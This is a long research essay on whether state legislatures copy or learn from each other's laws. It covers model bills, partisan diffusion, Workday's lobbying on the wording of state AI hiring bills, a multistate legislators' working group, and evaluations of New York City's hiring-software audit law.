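The text scores are harder to interpret for late adopters. Hansen and colleagues found that states copied more as a policy got older and as more states adopted it. They read this as states settling on a common text after a period of experiment, so late copying would result from earlier learning. The pattern might equally mean that later legislatures stopped checking. Hansen and colleagues also do not claim that their 12 policies represent state laws in general.

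### The results that governments heed

Governments with equally good staff may still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 wealthy countries. Fifteen had reduced the share of lost wages that benefits replaced, seven of them by more than ten percentage points. These cuts were politically dangerous, since a 1996 survey of 13 of the countries found that a majority in each opposed lower spending on the benefits. A government considering a cut therefore had reason to watch both unemployment and election results in countries that had already made one.

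On this policy, right-wing governments drew political lessons from other countries. They were more likely to imitate a cut if experience elsewhere suggested that a government could make it and still win re-election. Left-wing governments learned more from the policy's results, and were more likely to imitate a cut if unemployment had fallen.

The pattern may not hold for other policies. Right-wing governments already tended to favour benefit cuts, so news that the cuts worked may have changed their views little, while left-wing governments needed persuading. For a policy that the left likes, such as a higher minimum wage, right-wing governments might well be the ones that need persuading.

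Gilardi uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an existing belief with new evidence, to explain why people can learn from the same facts and still disagree. In a simple version, the new belief is an average of the old belief and the evidence, and each counts in proportion to how much information lies behind it. Suppose that five countries cut benefits and unemployment then falls by an average of 1 percentage point. One minister had expected a cut to raise unemployment by 2 points, and was as sure of this as if she had already seen it happen in ten countries. Another had expected no effect, with only one country's worth of confidence. Their new estimates of the change in unemployment are:

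- First minister: (10 × 2 + 5 × (−1)) / 15 = +1 point
- Second minister: (1 × 0 + 5 × (−1)) / 6 = about −0.8 points

Both ministers have learned correctly from the evidence, but the first still expects a cut to do harm. A researcher who looked only at whether she cut benefits would conclude that she had ignored the other countries.

Values can have the same effect even when people agree on the facts. Gilardi gives the example of liberal politicians who would oppose the death penalty even if someone proved that it reduced crime.

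In the experiment by Butler, Volden and colleagues, city officials showed less of this resistance when they learned that a policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. Officials who already liked a policy were also biased, as they were less willing to learn from cities run by the other party. This complicates the usual contrast between learning and following one's party, because an official may need to see a party colleague adopt a policy before taking its results seriously.

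### The growing role of party

Political party has become much more important to the spread of state laws. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, analysed 602 laws that spread among the 48 contiguous states between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they checked whether unusually many of the states most similar to it already had. They measured similarity in four ways: distance, population and economy, presidential votes, and party control of the state government.

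Each measure runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 if similar states have adopted the law about as often as expected by chance. Suppose 16 states have adopted a law, and the researchers count adopters among the 15 states nearest to the one they are studying. The score is 0.01 if five of those 15 have adopted it and almost 1 if ten have. All four measures use the same scale, so the researchers could compare their coefficients directly.

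From the 1950s to the 1990s, distance was the best predictor. In the 1970s its coefficient was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for similar presidential votes. By the 2010s the coefficient for distance was 0.42, but the one for similar votes had risen to 0.48. Shared party control was now the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. If such a state has a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year, moving from 0 to 1 on the party measure raises the chance to about 9%. The same move on the distance measure raises it to a little over 7%.

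States run by the same party may adopt the same laws because their voters want the same things. To check this, DellaVigna and Kim added survey data on voters' opinions, along with migration between states as a rough measure of how information travels. Similar opinions predicted adoption in both the early and recent decades. But adding these factors barely changed the coefficient for party control in the last two decades, which fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

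They also looked at states that moved from divided government to one-party control. After such a change between 1990 and 2020, a state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt laws that leaned towards the new governing party, relative to laws that leaned the other way. Laws without a partisan lean did not become more likely to pass, and the researchers found no such partisan effect between 1950 and 1989. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the similarity scores, which only show that some states' choices predict others'.

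Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, illustrates the change. States began to join the original programme in 1966, and 26 joined within a year. How a state voted did not affect how soon it joined. When the Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid in the 2010s, the federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states still tended to adopt the expansion late or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

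Party control had no visible influence on the spread of 28 state vaccination policies introduced since 1980, but it strongly predicted states' adoption of 76 COVID policies between 2019 and 2021.

DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the 602 policies worked, so their study does not directly test learning. For a smaller set of laws that economists had evaluated, they separated the effective laws from the rest. Party had become more important to the spread of both groups. That counts against the idea that states serve as laboratories for policy, though a state might still choose carefully among the laws of states controlled by the same party.

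They also simulated how a law that California introduced in 2000 would have spread. Under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, the law spread through the West and to some similar states elsewhere. Under the patterns of the 2010s, the early adopters were mostly Oregon, Washington and politically similar states in the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. So when northeastern states soon adopt a Californian law, that fits the recent party pattern regardless of what anyone there knew about the law's results.

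### Model bills and national networks

National groups often supply the text of laws that parties want. Interest groups or other organisations had circulated model bills for six of the 12 policies that Hansen and colleagues studied. States were more likely to adopt these policies, and the resulting laws scored about nine points higher for similarity. Even when a model bill existed, professional legislatures copied less than others.

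Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied drafts from the American Legislative Exchange Council, the conservative group whose faulty citation ended up in a Missouri bill. He found that legislators were more likely to rely on these drafts if they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business.

In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation. Most of these bills failed, but more than 2,100 became law. The reporters had compared nearly a million bills, so the copies made up about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search could find only copies of model bills the reporters already had, and it missed drafts that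 legislators had reworded.

Tyler and Gerken (2022), two law professors, go further in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*. They argue that states have weak reasons to experiment. A state that tries something new bears the risk of failure, while every other state can copy a success without taking that risk, and legislators are short of money and time. In their view, national networks of interest groups, activists and funders invent most policies and give politicians reasons to pass them.

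Some of the evidence fits well with the idea that networks supply states with bills. DellaVigna and Kim found no tendency for large and rich states to go first most often. One would expect that tendency if states invented their own laws, because those states can best afford the work. California was most often among the first adopters, but Connecticut also ranked near the top, while Florida and Texas were in the middle. Of the little over 700 policies in the main database they used, 187 came from the Uniform Law Commission, a national body. The growing role of party would also make sense if the networks have ties to parties. DellaVigna and Kim suggest lobbyists and suppliers of model bills as possible causes, but they did not test this.

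Other findings fit Tyler and Gerken's account less well. For most of the twentieth century, laws spread from neighbour to neighbour, and it isn't obvious why a national network would have produced that pattern unless it was organised by region. Professional legislatures rewrite much of what they receive. And the children's insurance programmes spread partly according to how well they performed, which no network could have known when drafting them. Tyler and Gerken may therefore be largely right about who invents policies, but states still test them, because only a government can put a law into force and find out what happens.

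National networks can also help governments learn. The Brazilian mayors heard about the research on tax letters at a national association's convention, and many probably would not have heard about it otherwise. Networks make learning easier when they pass evaluations from one government to another, but legislators can learn little from only a draft and a list of supporters.

### When learning is likely

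Officials seem most likely to learn from a policy's results when they can see and compare those results, when they have skilled staff to study them, and when the parties are not fighting over the policy. The evidence that visible results matter is partly circular, because researchers can detect this kind of learning only where they have results to measure. The evidence on staff is somewhat better because it comes from both cities and state legislatures, although big, well-funded governments differ from small ones in many other ways. The evidence on party is the most extensive, but it mostly shows which states follow which and gives less information about what their legislators knew.

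These conditions are often hard to meet at the same time. More professional governments tend to adopt new policies early, as Hansen and colleagues point out, and large cities were early to restrict smoking. Early adopters have the staff to study other governments' results, but few exist yet. By the time good evaluations exist, many of the governments that haven't adopted the policy have small staffs and are more likely to copy. California has the most professional legislature in the country, and it passed SB 53 before any similar law had produced results.

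It is plausible that copying usually outweighs learning if one compares the texts of laws, but other comparisons could give a different answer. In Hansen and colleagues' sample, the median law scored about 65 out of 100 for similarity to its closest predecessor, though laws on the same subject would share many words even without copying.

Copying has much weaker support as an explanation of why governments adopt laws. In Shipan and Volden's joint model of learning and imitation, an increase of one standard deviation in the learning measure raised the odds of adoption by about 68%, compared with about 20% for imitation. Their measure of learning was generous because it counted exposure to a policy, not knowledge of its effects. But no study of similar scope has found a larger effect for imitation.

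The findings also depend on which policies researchers chose to study. Those looking for evidence of learning have picked policies with clear results, such as children's insurance and unemployment benefits, while half the policies in the main study of copied text had model bills. Neither group is a representative sample of what legislatures pass. Copying is a reasonable first guess for a new and partisan law in a state with few legislative staff, but a poor one for an older law with well-known effects and support in both parties.

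## How much wording do AI bills share, and who supplies it?

Few AI bills are close copies of a model bill. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,804 American bills with three well-known model bills and found at most 25 close matches. Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group that has taken sides on some of these bills, conducted the study together. But a short phrase can matter more than pages of matching text. In early 2024, one company's phrase appeared in bills in six states within six weeks.

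### Counting close copies

Pham and colleagues collected bills that state legislators and members of Congress introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "automated decision system", and left out budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are mostly in Spanish. Of the 1,804 bills, 240 came from Congress and the rest from the states and Washington, D.C.

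The three model bills come from organisations with different aims. Workday, a large maker of human resources software, reportedly wrote one of them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, released its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) finalised its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

A program divided each text into sentences and dropped those with fewer than ten words. It then searched every bill for each remaining sentence of a model, using the partial fuzzy ratio, which slides a shorter text along a longer one to compare them. A sentence counted as a match if it scored at least 80 out of 100. Pham and colleagues called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences matched.

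| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where legislators introduced the similar bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York (1), Oklahoma (1), Rhode Island (1), Washington (1) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

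If no bill matched two models, then 25 bills matched one, or about 1.4% of the sample. That is slightly above the 1% that newspaper reporters, using a stricter standard, found for bills on all subjects.

The 1.4% figure understates the role of model bills in regulating companies, because most of the 1,804 bills dealt with other matters. Roughly 30% would have set up task forces, and many others concerned deepfakes. Pham and colleagues put 319 bills in a category for consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. If all 25 matches belonged there, they would make up almost 8% of that category.

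The dates also make it unclear who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, which came out in December of that year. Most of them are probably older than the model, so its drafters may have borrowed from them. ALEC finished its text after most legislatures had adjourned for the year, so the two similar bills from 2024 may be older too. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's draft, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether legislators had seen the draft or Workday had drawn on the bills.

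In one case the direction of copying is clear. The federal AI Civil Rights Act follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence, though it omits the model's section on data security. A senator introduced the bill in September 2024 with the support of the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU.

### What the count misses

The count leaves out every bill that copied another bill rather than one of the three models. This gap is large because several states considered bills modelled on Colorado's 2024 law. Pham and colleagues also analysed only the latest version of each bill, so a bill that began as a copy but changed in committee might no longer have matched.

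Connecticut's SB 2 shows how much the threshold matters. *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, a March 2024 investigation by the news site The Record, listed it among six state bills with language close to Workday's. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of that list and added a bill from Oklahoma, but SB 2 fell below their ten-sentence threshold. SB 2 is probably the most influential of these bills, since Colorado's legislators used it as their model.

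A similarity score can also be high when the meaning has changed. The phrases "a controlling factor in making a consequential decision" and "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision" score about 85 out of 100, which is enough for a match. But a law with the first phrase would cover far fewer AI systems, and lobbyists and advocates spent much of 2024 arguing over that word.

### Repetition within a state

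Other researchers have compared AI bills with one another. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation, analysed the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found four patterns of similarity:

- Legislators reintroduce a bill in the same state in a later session.
- They file near-duplicates in the same state within one session.
- Bills in different states use similar language.
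- Bills in different states and different sessions reuse text, but only to a limited extent.

Kim concludes that similarity often results from legislative routine and legislators' wish to signal a position, rather than from one state's influence on another. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on a similar set of bills, reports that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions.

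Repetition within a state can badly distort a simple count of similar bills. If a senator and a member of the lower house each file the same bill in three successive sessions, they produce six nearly identical texts and 15 matching pairs, all within one state. Researchers studying diffusion have to remove such pairs first.

Copied definitions matter in AI bills because they determine which companies have any duties at all. They are also hard to interpret, because many bills have the same basic design. In a 2024 report, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded largely by companies, found that state legislators most often regulated AI systems used in consequential decisions. Two drafters who chose that approach would both need to define "consequential decision", and either could have taken a definition from any of a dozen earlier bills.

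### Which states legislate

If states copied their neighbours, AI laws should cluster geographically. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, tested this with event history analysis, the method that Berry and Berry had used for lotteries. They found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. A state was not significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to adopt its first AI law if a neighbouring state or one with a similar ideology already had one.

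This result is weak evidence against diffusion. The analysis estimates that a neighbour's earlier law more than doubles the odds of adoption, but the margin of error runs from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by 15. With 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 laws, the analysis could have detected only a very large effect. It also counts a law that sets up a study committee the same as one that restricts insurers.

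Parinandi and colleagues found that states passed fewer AI laws when unemployment was high, and that states with larger economies passed more. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were also more likely to act, but the evidence for this was weaker. Inflation had a strong negative effect in their model, but they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so that result comes from comparing a few years.

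Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025 to find combinations of conditions that active states shared. They found two main combinations: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a fairly young population, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both. Inactive states tended to be Republican, or to have older and poorer populations.

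Denford and colleagues' list is much shorter than Pham and colleagues', which covers a shorter period, so some of the apparent inactivity may come from how Denford and colleagues selected bills. Texas also fits poorly with a partisan explanation, because Pham and colleagues count it among the states that introduced the most AI bills. And rich Democratic states may introduce similar bills because their voters want them, without influencing each other. Denford and colleagues did not include other states' laws among their conditions, so their results cannot separate voter demand from influence between states.

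Wealth seems to have a different effect once a bill has been introduced. Kim found that bills in states with larger economies were less likely to pass. A rich state can still pass more AI laws than others if it introduces enough bills, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Parinandi and colleagues. Kim also found that bills were more likely to pass if they had many co-sponsors, if the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, or if the state had greater institutional capacity.

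According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these committees have published reports. The paper cites research in which states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped legislators learn, or states already planning to regulate AI may have set up committees first.

### A comparison from schools

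State education departments have copied more openly. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a toolkit with model guidance. Wyoming's document reproduces the toolkit's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it.

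To find unacknowledged borrowing, the researchers searched for shared ten-word sequences and found 6,239. The number of copied passages is smaller, because the sequences overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. The researchers also found 88 shared sentences that were almost identical in meaning.

The departments also cited each other. Twenty-one of the 36 documents cite another state's work, 61 times in all. Memon and colleagues classed only eight of these citations as adoptions, in which a state took something specific and said so. Wisconsin, for instance, presents material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota builds on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI in schools. The other 53 citations are footnotes or entries in resource lists.

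States mostly cited guidance from a few states that had published early, above all Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. California published its guidance a month after Oregon, but only four states cited it. This is weak evidence against the idea that officials simply follow the biggest or most prestigious state. Documents from the same region did not share more sources than documents from different regions, and a state's politics had no clear relation to the topics its guidance covered.

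School guidance is only partly comparable to AI bills. It is not binding and companies have less reason to fight over it, so an education department risks little by borrowing text. But the guidance fits Tyler and Gerken's argument that national organisations supply many of the ideas that states seem to develop for themselves. It also shows how borrowing can be traced when officials name their sources, which legislators seldom do in a bill.

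### Workday's phrase

Workday, whose customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, makes software that helps employers screen job applicants. In 2023 it began urging state legislators to adopt similar rules for such tools. Chandler Morse, one of its lobbyists, told Maryland lawmakers that October that he was holding "active" discussions in at least five state capitals.

The Record obtained a draft of Workday's model bill, marked confidential, and found very similar language in six state bills from early 2024. Legislators introduced the bills in New York and Washington on 8 January, Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, Illinois on 8 February and California on 15 February.

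In all six states, the bills would cover a tool only if someone had developed, marketed or modified it to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Suppose an employer's software scores 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. If the vendor sells the scores as recommendations, it can argue that the recruiter makes the decision and that the law does not apply, even though the other 480 applicants lost their chance because of the software.

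Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, detailed the critics' case to Washington legislators in *Scherer Written Testimony Against WA HB 1951* (2024). He said that people often defer to automated recommendations even when they know nothing about the system's accuracy. Under the bill, he argued, a company would need to show only that it had not designed its tool to make final decisions, however employers used it. He added that the bill did little to make companies disclose their tools, so an applicant could not prove that a tool had been the controlling factor.

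Workday replied to The Record that the law should distinguish between a decision that AI controls and one for which an informed person remains accountable. Without such a distinction, a law covering any software with some influence on hiring might apply to a simple keyword search. But the company's wording depends on what the developer intended. A test based on how employers use the tool could draw the same distinction and be harder to evade.

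Critics also objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue and required no independent audits. Companies would instead assess the effects of their own systems, an approach Workday called a "tried and tested tool". Workday had an interest in the outcome because a rejected applicant was already suing it, alleging that its software discriminated. Workday said the lawsuit had no merit.

Several legislators were open about Workday's part in their bills. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who sponsored SB 2, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill, and that he was still refining his own bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said that he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and had spoken to a California legislator about her bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing California's bill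 quoted Morse as saying that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

The wording in Rhode Island and Illinois is harder to explain, because Workday said it had not lobbied on AI there. If that is true, legislators in those states may have copied a bill from elsewhere or received the draft from a colleague. The Record describes the draft as widely shared among lawmakers and their staff. Similar text in six states is therefore not evidence of six separate lobbying campaigns.

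The text also kept changing after legislators introduced it. According to Fortune (2024), Workday endorsed California's bill after legislators removed a provision that let citizens sue. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, so business was not united behind Workday's approach. Bauer-Kahan also learned about drafting from the other side, whose changes she accepted. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, says that she deleted a loophole in the definition of an automated decision tool and defined "substantial factor" to cover tools capable of influencing a decision.

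Only one bill in the first months of 2025 closely resembled Workday's model, compared with five in 2024. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall. That is plausible, though the numbers are small and the data end in April. Other organisations were promoting their own texts. Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) lists 11 bills in six states on which the advocacy group was working with legislators. The Communications Workers of America, a union, offers lawmakers its own drafts in *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), which also warns about "Workday Bills".

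### The multistate working group

Legislators also shared wording directly. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that Maroney first described his plans for a group on AI in May 2023. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. By October 2024, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 Republican and Democratic members from at least 45 states. Maroney hoped members would agree early on concepts and common definitions, then adapt them to their own states.

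The Future of Privacy Forum organised the meetings. Some were open to outside experts, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. Bethany Abbate spoke to it in January 2025 on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*). The Forum said speakers also included legal scholars, civil society leaders and regulators.

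The group's organisers and members described its role in legislation differently. In Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the organisers said that the group did not aim to advance specific policies, though individual members might release their own drafts. In December 2024 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an open letter signed by 62 member lawmakers from 32 states, including Maroney, Bauer-Kahan and Shavers. They wrote that they were working on legislation together and planned to release draft models by early January, but that no draft implied endorsement by other members.

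Opponents of state AI laws soon attacked the Forum's role. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, announced on 25 February 2025 that it would stop supporting the group. In his statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its earlier announcement of the group, he wrote that lawmakers set the agenda and that the Forum had been a neutral facilitator. He also said that over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector and that its federal grants had not paid for this work.

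Six weeks later Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded the Forum's records. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he accused the Forum of having a political agenda and of refusing to name most of the group's members. He claimed in a footnote that the Forum had helped develop Colorado's law and bills in Virginia and Texas. Polonetsky had already denied any part in the Texas bill. He said its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had written it with help from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

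Cruz's letter shows that the Forum supported some of the ideas in these bills and that their sponsors took part in the group, but it gives no evidence that the Forum wrote them. Maroney called the Forum's help "purely" administrative in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the organisers did not publish a full list of members and participants agreed not to report what others had said. If anyone presented evidence about how earlier laws had worked, the public record would not show it.

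The dispute crossed party lines. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* notes that free-market and consumer groups both disliked the bills that came out of the group. Free-market critics thought the required assessments would slow innovation. Consumer groups objected that companies could escape the requirements through "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee approving whatever the software recommended.

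Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill in March 2025, and Capriglione replaced his with a much narrower version. The group was "on pause" by April, according to Maroney, who expected another organisation to take over. But its members drafted a letter together in May opposing a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

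That September, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a forum for state legislators. Kshirsagar (2025) wrote in *The State AI Policy Forum* that legislators needed evidence about what AI systems do and which policies might work. The forum was meant to build knowledge rather than promote particular outcomes. Its meetings are also private, so it will be just as hard to find out whether legislators use what they hear.

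### The example of privacy law

Maroney had used the same method before. He wrote Connecticut's data privacy law, which passed in 2022 after three years of work, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024). Connecticut was the fifth state with a comprehensive privacy law (Bracy, *US state AI legislation in 2025*). The Record reports that many states later copied Connecticut's version, partly because Maroney led a group of legislators who wanted their privacy laws to match. The AI group grew out of that effort.

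Companies had influenced those laws too. The Record describes the technology industry's work on AI bills as a repeat of Amazon's approach to privacy, in which the company helped write legislation that several states used as a model. Maroney told Pluribus News that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from the industry that it disliked having to follow different rules in each state.

The precedent of privacy laws helps explain how similar AI bills could appear in many states so soon. The legislators already knew each other and had seen a shared text pass in one state after another. From that experience they could learn what was likely to pass, which is political learning, but not whether privacy laws had improved anyone's privacy or whether the same approach would suit AI.

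Maroney also borrowed from another state. In 2025 he proposed to update Connecticut's privacy law with limits on data collection that drew partly on Maryland's newer law. He also revised SB 2 after it failed in 2024, even while legislators elsewhere were using the failed version. Pluribus News reported that most of the changes clarified which systems the bill covered, and that one would exempt some companies using off-the-shelf AI from certain duties.

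### Should states share wording?

Shavers defended the practice, arguing that conflicting state laws would be hard for companies to comply with. A company that sells the same hiring tool in ten states could assess it once if all ten used the same definitions and required the same information. If the definitions differed, its lawyers would have to check whether each law applied, and a small company might decide not to sell in some states. Shared wording can also help the public, because a court's interpretation in one state gives people elsewhere some idea of what their own law means.

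Legislators also need help with drafting because many serve part-time with few staff. Jarrell Cook, another Workday lobbyist, told Washington lawmakers that most of them did not run for office thinking about AI as often as his company did. *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*, an announcement from Future Caucus, a network of younger legislators, likewise says that many state lawmakers lack access to deep technical expertise. Without a borrowed draft, these lawmakers may end up with a worse one or none at all.

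However, these arguments support any common text, and the critics objected to the particular text that Workday offered. Companies would save just as much on legal advice if every state adopted a broad definition of a covered tool. Workday's definition would save them more only because it would leave many tools outside the law. Legislators who are short of time are also the least likely to notice such a difference, especially if the draft comes from a colleague they trust.

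Advocates for workers have therefore also tried to influence the wording that bills share. Scherer's organisation helped promote civil rights standards for hiring tools, and Scherer (2024) compared state bills to see which included the standards' main provisions. A legislator with both the company's draft and such a comparison can see what each would leave out.

Wording is also easier to change before it becomes law. California could easily change its definition because its bill had not passed and few companies had prepared for it. Once several states have enacted the same wording, a state that wants to close a loophole must depart from the others, and companies can object that it is creating the patchwork of state laws the shared text was meant to prevent.

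## What evidence about results did lawmakers have, and did they use it?

Most lawmakers who borrowed from an earlier AI law had no results to study, because they acted before its requirements applied or within a few months afterward. The main exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023. Researchers found that few employers visibly complied with it, and state auditors found that the city enforced it badly. Later bills made some of the changes those findings suggest, but lawmakers may have had other reasons for making them.

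### Dates in force and dates copied

For each law, the table lists the date its duties began and the date of a later law or bill that resembles it, whether or not the later drafters copied it directly.

| Earlier law | Duties began | Later law or bill | Results public by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | July 2023 | New York State bill on hiring tools, introduced 28 February 2024 | A count of employers that posted audits and notices |
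| EU AI Act | 2 February 2025 for the first bans; high-risk duties due from 2 December 2027 | Colorado's SB 24-205, signed 17 May 2024 | None |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Never | Virginia's bill, vetoed March 2025 | None |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | New York's chapter amendment, signed 27 March 2026 | A watchdog's claim that one company had broken the law |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Illinois's SB 315, signed July 2026 | The same claim, and first reports of a serious incident that month |

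Colorado's legislators had even less evidence about results than the table suggests, because their immediate model, Connecticut's SB 2, had not become law anywhere.

New York agreed on its amendments before SB 53 took effect. It also had a possible reason to match California that was unrelated to how well SB 53 works. As early as October 2025, MultiState wrote that the two states' rules might align, and that this could help both laws survive a federal challenge.

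It can still be sensible for lawmakers to act before they have evidence of a law's results. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. But a lawmaker who acts early for this reason is relying on a forecast rather than learning from another state's experience.

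### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and gender bias, and must post the audit online. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city council passed the law in 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection delayed the start twice while it wrote the detailed rules.

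Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers had responded after five months. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers posted no audit, but they may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool. The city's rules make that easy, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

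Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 40% on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The employer needs an audit. If it cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, it no longer needs one, although the same software can still lead to an applicant's rejection. Outsiders can't see these weights, so someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

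The audits that employers did post are hard to interpret too. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators traditionally treat a lower ratio as a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost far more.

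The study therefore measured only part of companies' compliance with the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring. Their findings still offer practical lessons for other lawmakers, especially about letting companies decide whether a law applies to them.

The second evaluation came from the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, in December 2025. His office audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found one. The 17 are instances rather than companies,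 so they do not show what share of employers broke the law.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that state auditors criticized the city for, among other things, handling complaints inconsistently and doing little proactive enforcement. Wright and colleagues had already explained that complaints were a poor basis for enforcement because applicants seldom know whether software affected their application, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. The city department that enforces the law has promised to adopt most of the state comptroller's recommendations.

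### Did later bills avoid the same mistake?

If legislators elsewhere had learned from these results, their bills would probably cover more tools and leave employers less room to exempt themselves. Wright and colleagues' paper is dated June 2024, but The Wall Street Journal reported its main numbers that January, so legislators could have used them in bills from early 2024 onwards.

Colorado's first AI act went further than New York City's law. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, a term it defined to include output that helped with the decision and could change its outcome. A hiring score with 30% of the weight could easily meet that test. Colorado also put duties on developers, whereas New York City regulated only employers, who often lack the data an auditor needs. California's Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also widened the definition in her bill.

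However, the six bills with Workday's "controlling factor" wording date from the same months, and their test was about as narrow as the city's. Legislators who wanted broader wording also didn't need the New York data. Matt Scherer's objection, that a company could avoid such a test by describing its software as advisory, requires only the text. Colorado's wider definition may therefore reflect a lesson from the wording of narrower tests rather than from New York's results. A hearing transcript or staff memo that mentioned the New York employers would be better evidence than the definition that legislators learned from results.

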